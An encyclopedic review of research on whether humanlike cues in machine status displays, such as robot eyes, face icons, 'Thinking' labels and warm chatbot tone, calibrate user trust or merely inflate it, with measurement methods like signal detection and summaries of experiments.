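# Humanlike cues in machine status displays: do they calibrate trust or only raise it?

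## What humanlike status displays are and why their effect on trust is disputed

A status display is any output by which a machine shows its current state, such as what it is doing, what it intends, how certain it is or whether it has failed. Examples include the hourglass on an old computer screen and the beep of a reversing lorry. Robots, cars and chatbots now often show their state with humanlike cues. In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the small robot Cozmo a pair of eyes on its screen that look left to suggest a left turn. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) put an icon of a confused face on a simulated car's instrument panel to warn drivers that the automation was uncertain. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for the chatbot Claude, describes a "Thinking" label with a timer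 that users see while they wait for an answer.

All three displays contain an anthropomorphic (humanlike) cue, a machine feature that resembles a human body, voice, emotion or way of thinking. The eyes and the face are obvious cues, but the label is easier to miss because its wording is now common in products. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a "Thinking" slider that lets users choose how much effort the model uses. The label "Processing" would give users much the same information without comparing the model to a mind.

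Researchers disagree about how humanlike cues affect people's trust. A human form may make a machine's state easier to read, so that people rely on the machine when it is working well and step in when it is not. Or it may make the machine seem more capable than it is, so that people trust it more whether it is right or wrong.

### What a display reports and what form it takes

A status display has content, the state it reports, and a form, the way it reports that state. The content is usually an activity, an intention, a degree of certainty or a failure. Humanlike forms include a face, a gaze, a voice, a body signal such as a simulated heartbeat, and words that people normally use to describe themselves. Almost any content can take a humanlike form or a plain one.

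| What the display reports | A humanlike form | A plain form |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The word "Thinking" | A progress bar |
| Intention | Eyes that look left | An arrow or a turn signal |
| Certainty | A confused face | A percentage |
| Failure | A spoken apology | An error code |

The distinction between a display's content and its form matters when judging what caused an effect. If drivers who see a confused face on the panel do better than drivers with no display, the cause may be the face itself or the information that the automation was uncertain, which an amber lamp might have conveyed just as well. To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the content constant and change the form. Ebisu and colleagues wrote eight messages for Cozmo (waiting, agreement, left, right, forward, a collision with a wall, contact with a hazard, arrival at the goal) and drew each one both as eyes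 and as an icon in the style of street signs and emoticons. The two sets overlap slightly, because an emoticon is often a small face. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019) compares a turning head with an LED turn signal for a single message, the side on which a robot will pass a pedestrian.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine or another person to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting an answer or leaving an autopilot unwatched.

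Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. According to Lee and See, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude, and other factors also affect intentions and behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. An operator with little confidence in their own skill is more inclined to hand over control, regardless of how much they trust the machine. A display could therefore raise trust without changing behaviour.

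People can overrely on a machine, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a flooded road, or underrely on it, as when a driver ignores the app's correct warning of a traffic jam. Lee and See call these errors misuse and disuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the equipment could have brought.

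Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how far trust rises and falls as capability does. A person who trusts a machine moderately at both its best and its worst has poor resolution, even if moderate trust is about right on average. Their third measure, temporal specificity, is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. A status display can help most with temporal specificity because it describes the machine's current state, while a manual or an accuracy figure describes the machine in general.

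On this view, a rise in trust is good only where trust was too low. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is therefore to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". But Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust. They cite an early study that defined calibration by behaviour, as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability. Lee and See's version has the advantage of separating trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, so researchers can ask whether a face on a dashboard changed either one.

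### Why people respond socially to machines

The main reason to expect people to treat a face on an instrument panel differently from a fuel gauge is "Computers are Social Actors", an idea from the 1990s that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural". People answer a polite computer politely, bring gendered expectations to a computer with gender cues, and favour a computer that belongs to their own team. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), they did so even while explicitly denying that a computer warranted such treatment.

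Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this response mindless because people apply the rule without considering whether it fits. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) points out that they distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a sincere belief that the machine has human characteristics. So a person can respond to Cozmo's eyes as eyes while knowing that they are pixels. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature of the machine, and its presence does not show what anyone believes about the machine.

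Some people do form the belief, at least for a while. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* summarises an account by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which people see human traits in things when something calls up their knowledge of humans, when they want to understand what the thing is doing, or when they want company. Status displays are likely to meet the first two conditions, because a face or a voice calls up knowledge of humans and people usually consult a status display to find out what the machine is doing.

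Researchers disagree about how much of the original idea still holds. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reported that the effect had disappeared for ordinary desktop machines, and attributed the earlier findings to novelty. The first participants used computers daily, but mainly for word processing and e-mail, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) grants that desktop computers may be an exception but maintains that the core assumption remains valid, with later extensions of the theory to explain responses to social robots. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that the useful question is now which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again; eyes and voices are obvious candidates.

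Very capable chatbots complicate the dispute further. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original studies used simple machines with fixed rules and no memory of earlier conversations. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) reports preliminary observations that some users of powerful language models no longer expect humanlike limits from them. These users want speed and precision, and may find humility or tact a waste of time. If that is right, such a user might dismiss "I'm not quite sure" as padding and miss the warning.

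### Two opposite expectations

The social response supports the case for humanlike displays and the case against them.

The argument for humanlike displays is that people can read them without training. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor has very little time to interpret it, but has a lifetime's practice in judging where other people are about to walk. *Unclogging Our Arteries* proposes that people apply this knowledge to the robot. In their introduction, Ebisu and colleagues similarly suggest that humanlike features help people interpret a robot by mimicking familiar signs of attention, emotion and intent.

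This only works if the machine's signal means the same thing as the human one. Ebisu and colleagues mention a distinction from semiotics, the study of signs, between an index and a symbol. An index has a non-arbitrary link to what it signifies, as a footprint does to a foot, while a symbol's meaning must be learned. A human glance is much like an index, because people tend to look where they are about to go. A robot doesn't need to look where it is going, so its cartoon eyes match its plans only as well as the programmer arranged. The movement itself can also differ from a person's in small ways. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, the robot's whole head turns, but its eyes never settle on a point in front of it as a person's would. The paper says this may make the signal ambiguous, or people may simply read a robot's gaze differently from a human one.

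The case against humanlike displays is that people infer more from them than the machine's status. Lee and See warned in 2004 that when a machine converses through speech, people may attribute human characteristics to it, form false expectations and trust it inappropriately. They argued that trust between people depends heavily on motives such as loyalty and goodwill. Automation embodies its designers' purposes but has no motives of its own, yet people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human traits such as speech. Eyes may have a similar effect. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports that people more readily credit a robot with independent action and emotional experience if it has eyes.

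A confused face on a car's display invites passengers to judge the automation as they would a human driver. When a human driver looks confused, passengers learn that something is wrong and that the driver has noticed. They may reasonably conclude that a calm driver is in control. A passenger who applies this reasoning to an automated car may relax whenever the confused face is absent, even when the automation is wrong and has registered no uncertainty.

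The two expectations are compatible. Lee and See suggested that designers might use degrees of synthetic speech to calibrate trust, much as people trust a picture less when it is blurred, but they also urged care with speech. The same voice might convey doubt efficiently and also suggest an understanding that the machine does not have.

### Informative and uninformative cues

Whether a humanlike cue calibrates trust or only raises it depends largely on whether the cue is informative. An informative cue changes with something the user needs to know, such as the chance that the machine is wrong. For example, a confused face that appears when the automation is uncertain is informative, whereas a friendly face that never changes is uninformative, as is any cue that varies at random.

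A cue can be informative about one thing and not about another. Cozmo's eyes looked in the direction the robot suggested going. But the robot could not detect some of the hazards in its maze, and its eyes looked the same whether the suggestion was good or bad. Similarly, the timer beside "Thinking" shows how long the model has been working, but not whether a longer wait makes the answer more likely to be correct.

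In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) define a trustworthiness cue as any information in a system that can contribute to a user's judgment of trust. The definition is deliberately broad and includes accuracy figures, certificates and the visual design of the page. Users can process these cues systematically, by examining and weighing the information, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb. They use heuristics especially when they lack the ability or motivation to do more. For example, people may assume that a system that explains itself must be capable, without considering what the explanation contains.

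The rule is an obvious concern for chatbots. Anthropic provides a summary of Claude's thought process in an expandable section and suggests that reviewing it can help users verify how Claude reached its conclusion. Reviewing the summary is systematic processing, which requires users to open the section and read it. Users who don't open it may notice only that it exists.

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted when it meets three conditions. The people who built the system must use it truthfully. It must be relevant, meaning it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind the model or the soundness of its process. And it must lead its intended users to well-calibrated judgments of whatever it reflects. Uninformative cues fail the relevance condition. Liao and Sundar single out "prominent irrelevant" cues, which shape trust without reflecting the model's quality. They accept that some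 of these cues are unavoidable because they serve other purposes, and advise designers to make them less conspicuous while users are still forming an opinion.

A relevant cue can still fail the calibration condition, because that condition depends on how people interpret the cue. A confused face might match the automation's uncertainty exactly, yet drivers might take it for decoration or a sign of engine trouble. Liao and Sundar expect calibration to be more likely if users have the ability and motivation to think a cue through, or if the cue does not trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. Since people cannot do without rules of thumb, the two researchers want designers to make the natural ones better founded. For example, people can fairly take hesitation as a sign of doubt in a human speaker, and they could do the same with a machine if its designers made its voice hesitate when, and only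 when, the machine was likely to be wrong.

Truthfulness is harder to ensure, since a company can profit from unwarranted trust in its product. Liao and Sundar draw on the idea from evolutionary theory that signals are more reliable when they are too expensive to fake. They recommend that the industry favour expensive cues such as independent certification and thorough documentation. By this standard most humanlike cues are weak evidence, since a cartoon face, for example, costs about the same to draw for a good machine as for a bad one.

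To test calibration itself, Liao and Sundar propose varying the model's quality and measuring whether users' trust changes to match. They treat the result as a matter of degree. They also concede that such tests require substantial resources and that a cue that works for one group of users may not work for another.

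## How to tell calibrated trust from raised trust

A simple way to evaluate a humanlike display is to ask people to rate their trust in the machine from one to seven, with and without the display. Suppose the average rises from four to five. This is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little without the display. The ratings alone are not enough to determine this, because they measure only trust, and calibration also depends on how reliable the machine is.

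For this reason, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. They searched more than 1000 papers and kept 96 that related people's trust to what the system could do. They noticed that many healthcare papers aimed to raise trust regardless of the system's abilities.

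### Comparing trust with capability

If trust (T) and capability (C) share a scale from 0 to 100, Lee and See's definitions of calibration and resolution translate into simple formulas:

calibration error = T − C

resolution = change in T ÷ change in C

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of history questions correctly but only 50% of legal ones. A user who expects 70% on both subjects has an average calibration error and a resolution of zero. If a friendly face raises both expectations to 80%, resolution stays at zero and the average error grows to 10 points. A better display might move the expectations to 85% for history and 55% for law, which would raise resolution to 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Average trust would still be 70%, so a questionnaire about the chatbot as a whole would show no benefit from this display, even though it would make the friendly face look like a success.

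Lee and See call this kind of precision functional specificity: the person's trust distinguishes between the machine's functions.

The formulas are hard to apply in practice because a trust rating of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often compare ratings of more and less reliable systems, such as versions that are right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. If the ratings rise with reliability, people have noticed the difference, but they may still overtrust every version. Correlating trust with reliability has a similar weakness, since a person who trusts reliable systems too much and unreliable ones too little can still produce a high correlation.

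Eighteen of the surveyed papers instead compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants searching a set of images for dangerous vehicles could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could work out how many images a participant ought to delegate.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

Behaviour also allows a finer test of whether people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong, and users accept or reject each one. Display A uses a warm, confident voice that never changes, while Display B uses a voice that hesitates when the answer is likely to be wrong. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

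| | No cue | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 87% | 72% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 29% | 10% | 10% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 65 | 69 | 84 |

Both displays raise acceptance and cut underreliance to 10%. But display A raises overreliance from 50% to 80%, while display B lowers it to 30%.

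Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, condenses the two error rates into a measure of skill and a measure of leniency. It assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of being sound. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the user sets a threshold and accepts whatever exceeds it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people who take advice from AI:

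d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52.

The first measure, d′, is discrimination, or how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero if they accept both equally often and rises as they get better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is response bias. It is negative if people are generally inclined to accept outputs and positive if they are generally inclined to reject them. The formulas assume that people's impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones.

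With no cue, H is 50/70 and F is 15/30, so d′ is about 0.57 and c is −0.28. With display A, d′ falls to 0.44 and c falls to −1.06. With display B, d′ rises to 1.81 and c changes only slightly, to −0.38. Display A therefore made users much more lenient and slightly worse at spotting errors, whereas display B mainly made them better at spotting errors.

The same measures work for machines that act instead of answering. For an automated car, acceptance means leaving the automation in control. H is how often the driver does this when the car can handle the situation, and F is how often the driver does it when the car can't.

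### Why more correct decisions can mislead

Display A made users worse at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, but it raised the number of correct decisions from 65 to 69 because the assistant is usually right. Users rejected 13 fewer right answers and accepted 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of four. If they had accepted every answer, they would have made 70 correct decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general rule that as people follow more of an AI's recommendations, their accuracy converges on the AI's own.

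The gain from display A also depends on the assistant's accuracy and the stakes. If users kept the same acceptance rates but the assistant were right less than about 62% of the time, display A would reduce the number of correct decisions. Even at 70% accuracy, it would do net harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it easily could be when the assistant advises on drug doses.

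*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the threshold that suits the stakes. It treats the task as catching errors; restated for accepting answers, the formula is:

β* = (P(wrong) ÷ P(right)) × ((value of rejecting a wrong answer + cost of accepting one) ÷ (value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one))

The user should accept an answer when the impression it gives is at least β* times as typical of right answers as of wrong ones. If all the stakes are equal, β* is 30/70, or about 0.43, so users should accept even an answer whose impression is twice as typical of wrong answers. The corresponding criterion is c = ln(β*) ÷ d′. With no cue it is about −1.5, so users who had accepted 65 answers were too cautious, and display A moved them in a useful direction.

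But greater leniency helps only a little. If users could discriminate only as well as they do without a cue, they would make about 71 correct decisions even with the ideal criterion, compared with 84 with Display B.

Real data contain both problems. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so following its advice more often would have helped them a great deal. A display that only raises trust can therefore be useful where people rely far too little on a good machine, but it doesn't help them deal with the machine's errors.

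*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result like a mild version of display A. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

Overall accuracy can also hide a shift in people's criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but those who saw the AI's recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower, meaning that they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. People who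 knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criteria were no different. Readiness to see a theme is not quite the same as readiness to accept advice, but overall accuracy can hide a shift in either.

Accuracy is still the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance.

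### What people thought before the advice

Acceptance alone does not reveal whether the machine changed anyone's mind. A user who accepts a right answer may have recognised that it was right, or may have held the same opinion already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. They ignore cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

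relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switches to the right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person keeps their right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Someone who always defers to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. With the highlighting, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust ratings were almost identical (4.45 and 4.40 out of seven), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

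Signal-detection measures suggest that the high RSR mostly reflected people's reluctance to change their minds, although the researchers took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People kept their own answer about 72% of the time when it was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong. In a task with two possible answers, RAIR is the hit rate for disagreements and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Computed from the group averages, d′ is only about 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it.

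Leaving out initial agreement also has a drawback: neither ratio captures the harm when a user and a chatbot make the same mistake and a confident voice reassures the user. Raees and Papangelis note that the older method, which uses only the advice and the final decision, counts this as overreliance. The 22 experiments they reviewed are split almost evenly between the two methods.

### How people infer trustworthiness, and why ratings and behaviour differ

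People cannot observe a machine's trustworthiness directly. They infer it from cues, according to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), much as they might conclude that a talkative stranger in colourful clothes is an extravert. Even a colleague's opinion or a delay before an answer can serve as a cue. The paper's trustworthiness assessment model adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another.

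The model distinguishes how trustworthy a system actually is from how trustworthy a person thinks it is. Actual trustworthiness depends partly on that person's standards and circumstances. A diagnostic tool with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice but not for an expert who does better without it. If a tool detects melanoma more accurately on light skin than on dark, it is more trustworthy for a patient with light skin than for one with dark skin, even if both have the same standards.

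Perception matches reality only if the cues are relevant and available, and the person detects them and then interprets and weighs them properly. Display B's hesitant voice is relevant and available, but a user in a noisy room may not notice the hesitation, or may blame a slow connection. Display A's confident voice is irrelevant but easy to notice, and people may give it a lot of weight, a risk that Schlicker and colleagues warn about for humanlike design in general. The model is theoretical and comes with no new experiment, but it helps locate where a display goes wrong.

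Behaviour also depends on more than trust. People may do a job themselves when a mistake would be serious, even if they trust the system, or save effort by accepting advice from a system they don't trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 example in which information about an expert system improved people's judgement of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

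A questionnaire at the end of a session usually asks about the machine as a whole, while reliance varies from one output to the next. Users of display B might therefore report hardly any more trust than before, even if they had become far better at deciding which answers to accept. Ratings can show what people believe about a machine, but not whether a display helps them catch the machine's errors.

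### What a decisive experiment needs

A test can tell calibrated trust from raised trust only if the machine is sometimes wrong. Users accept 63 of 70 right answers with both display A and display B, so right answers alone can't distinguish the two. Schemmer and colleagues included more wrong answers by selecting reviews so that their AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on exactly half. The drawback is that participants worked with a much less reliable adviser than they would in ordinary use, and the best level of acceptance changes with reliability.

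A study also needs enough failures to measure. With the 100 answers in the invented example, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.44 could easily be noise, although the rise to 1.81 could not. Small samples also produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31.

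Whether people can learn when to trust a machine also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all the errors are random and nothing signals them, the best policy is to follow the machine always or never, depending on whether the machine or the person is more accurate on average. To help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones, a display must either change when errors are likely or prompt people to examine the outputs more closely.

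Finally, the experiment needs a comparison display that gives the same information in a non-human form. For the hesitant voice, this could be a plain tone that sounds before the answers on which the voice hesitates. A tone is a fairer comparison than a light, because people can miss a light when they are looking elsewhere. Adding a voice that never hesitates and a tone that sounds before every answer would give an informative and an uninformative version of both the humanlike and the plain display.

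If the hesitant voice and the informative tone raise d′ equally, the benefit comes from the information alone. If the voice raises d′ more, people find the information easier to use in human form. If both voices make people more willing to accept answers than the matching tones do, but d′ is the same, the human form has only raised trust.

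## Human likeness that says nothing about the machine's state

Many humanlike cues stay the same whatever the machine is doing, so users can't learn from them when to doubt it. A chatbot named David has the same name whether its answer is right or wrong, and a cheerful assistant is usually just as cheerful when it is mistaken. Profile pictures, emojis and friendly greetings are similar.

Constant cues could still change how people use a machine. Like the warm voice of display A, a friendly tone might make people more willing to accept whatever the machine produces. It might also make them more forgiving, so that their trust hardly falls when the machine gets worse. Or people may care only about how good the answers are, in which case a name and a smile would make little difference.

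### Average effects on trust and performance

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined 44 comparisons, involving 4,147 people, between more humanlike and more machinelike versions of social robots, including virtual characters. Participants trusted the humanlike versions more, but the effect was small, with an average correlation between human likeness and trust of 0.14 to 0.17. The lower figure treats results reported only as "non-significant" as zero correlations, and the higher one leaves them out.

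Suppose one person uses the humanlike version of a robot and another uses the machinelike version. With a correlation of this size, the first person would report more trust about 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if human likeness made no difference.

The effect varied with the kind of cue:

| Humanlike cue | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 0.13 |
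| Language | 0.22 |
| Face (expressions and gaze) | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement | 0.20 to 0.31 |

Appearance and voice had the smallest effects, and they usually stay constant throughout a task. Expressions, gaze and movement can change with what the robot is doing, so some of their larger effect may come from the information they carry. Language is the main exception to this pattern, since a warm way of speaking is often constant too. The estimates for expressions, gaze and movement are less certain, because each rests on four to eight comparisons.

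Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons why a human appearance had so little effect. A very humanlike robot can seem eerie if it falls short of a real person, and people may have grown used to humanlike characters. People may also trust a plain machine because they assume that machines are objective and reliable, and adding a human face may reduce that trust.

A second meta-analysis, by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, also covers performance. The researchers searched more than 4,800 articles and found 78 studies they could use, with about 6,000 participants. According to TU Berlin's summary, *Friend or Tool?* (2021), humanlike design generally improved people's perceptions of robots, attitudes toward them and reactions to them. But the researchers found no evidence that it made robots seem safer or improved performance on tasks that people and robots did together, so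 people may find a robot more intelligent and likeable without working any better with it.

The favourable results come mainly from social robotics, where the robot is a partner in care or education. In industry, where people use robots as tools, Roesler says that a humanlike design can disguise the robot's practical purpose and so reduce trust. The design features that helped most suited the task, such as eye movements that, unlike eyes painted on the casing, signal what the robot is currently processing.

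Neither average reveals whether the robots deserved the extra trust. Only experiments that also vary the machine's reliability bear on that question.

### Trust in a machine that makes mistakes

In the doctoral thesis *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) asked 44 people, mostly students, to work out where 30 street and landscape images came from. Participants had 90 seconds for each image and received suggestions from two teammates, supposedly an AI and a human, whose answers Bailey had prepared in advance. The human was right 30% of the time. The AI was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest.

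Some participants worked with a plain AI that only stated its answer. Others worked with "Pixie", which introduced itself by name, expressed enthusiasm about joining the team and wrote warmly. After each image, participants rated which teammate had influenced them more, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). They then saw the correct location, so they could track how good the AI was.

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 90% of the time | Difference |
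|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the plain AI | 61.5 | 76.8 | 15.3 |
| Influence of Pixie | 65.2 | 68.8 | 3.6 |
| Correct answers with the plain AI | 46% | 73% | 27 points |
| Correct answers with Pixie | 54% | 69% | 15 points |

Pixie's humanlike manner made its influence depend less on its accuracy but did not raise its influence overall. The plain AI had much less influence when it was less accurate, while Pixie had only slightly less. If we use influence as a stand-in for trust and divide each difference by the 30-point gap in accuracy, the rough resolution is 0.51 for the plain AI and 0.12 for Pixie. Average influence was similar, at 69 for the plain AI and 67 for Pixie.

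Ratings of the AI's intelligence followed the same pattern. Participants rated the plain AI 0.87 points lower when it was less accurate, but Pixie only 0.18 points lower.

Bailey concludes that human traits can reduce the trust lost to poor reliability, and warns that this could lead people to rely on an AI too much. But in this experiment people relied on the AI too little. The two teammates usually disagreed, and most participants had no way of knowing the answer themselves. Always copying the AI would have scored about 60% with the less accurate version and 90% with the more accurate one, better than any of the four groups did. At the lower accuracy, Pixie's users may have done better than the plain AI's users because they didn't switch to the human teammate, who was wrong even more often. If the human had been competent, sticking with Pixie could have led to more wrong answers.

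The result is also fragile, because each combination had only 11 participants and the difference in sensitivity to accuracy between Pixie and the plain AI was barely significant (p = .042). The two also differed in more than friendliness. Bailey modelled Pixie's messages on the human teammate's, which drew on clues such as architecture and road signs, while the plain AI gave only its conclusion. Participants may have stayed with Pixie because it appeared to have reasons.

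Bailey's next experiment isolated a smaller cue, emojis. Forty-three people did the same kind of task with an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its messages contained face emojis in one block of ten images, emojis of objects such as flags in another, and no emojis in a third. Average trust was between 63 and 66 out of 100 in all six combinations of emoji and accuracy. Emojis made the AI more likeable and slightly raised ratings of its performance, by 2.5 points out of 100 at most, but had no detectable effect on trust.

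This result leaves open whether emojis harm calibration. Even without emojis, the ratings people gave after each image didn't vary with the AI's accuracy, so emojis couldn't have made them less sensitive to it. One possible reason is that the version without emojis was already quite humanlike. Bailey had used ChatGPT to write all the AI's messages in the style of a person playing a geography game, so even the plainest version was more like Pixie than like the terse AI of the first experiment.

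### Warmth and wrong answers

A larger experiment tested whether a warm tone makes people accept a chatbot's errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links to sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

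Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional words, and end with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Because the rewriting preserved the content, this comparison isolates tone better than the one between Pixie and the plain AI.

Participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (an effect of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = .030). A person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

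Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on overreliance, but agreement with right answers rose by almost the same amount (0.66). That increase narrowly missed significance (p = .057), which is not a good reason to treat the two effects as different. In signal detection terms, the warm tone seems to have changed people's response bias and left their discrimination about the same, much as display A did. The evidence for this shift is only moderate, because the effect on agreement was not significant across all answers combined (p = .077).

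Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, as one would expect if it made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, when half the answers were wrong. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same shift might raise accuracy slightly, as it did with display A.

The warm tone didn't detectably change how often people checked, either. Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. If warmth affects people's readiness to agree but not their checking habits, a search button beside the chatbot won't necessarily counteract it.

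### Large experiments in which trust did not rise

If human likeness generally inflates trust, large experiments should detect it easily. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 participants in ten countries. The first surveyed people who had chatted with an ordinary version of GPT-4o. The second compared more and less humanlike versions of the chatbot, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

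The researchers varied two groups of cues, design and sociability. For design, the humanlike version had a human icon and a local first name, wrote informally, used emojis and varied its speed to mimic human pauses. For sociability, the humanlike version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Participants chatted for about five minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

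The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a game with real money. Each participant received 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI then decided how much to return. Participants who expect the AI to share fairly should send more points than those who don't.

Using both sets of cues together raised ratings of the chatbot's human likeness by 0.39 on a five-point scale. But people sent almost the same number of points, on average, to the most and least humanlike versions (p = .97). With about 600 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference as large as the average in Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly overall either.

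Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest the cues failed because they did not change what people thought of the chatbot's abilities. Ratings of its competence and intelligence stayed about the same. If people base their trust on whether the AI can help them and whether its goals match theirs, a friendlier manner may not be enough.

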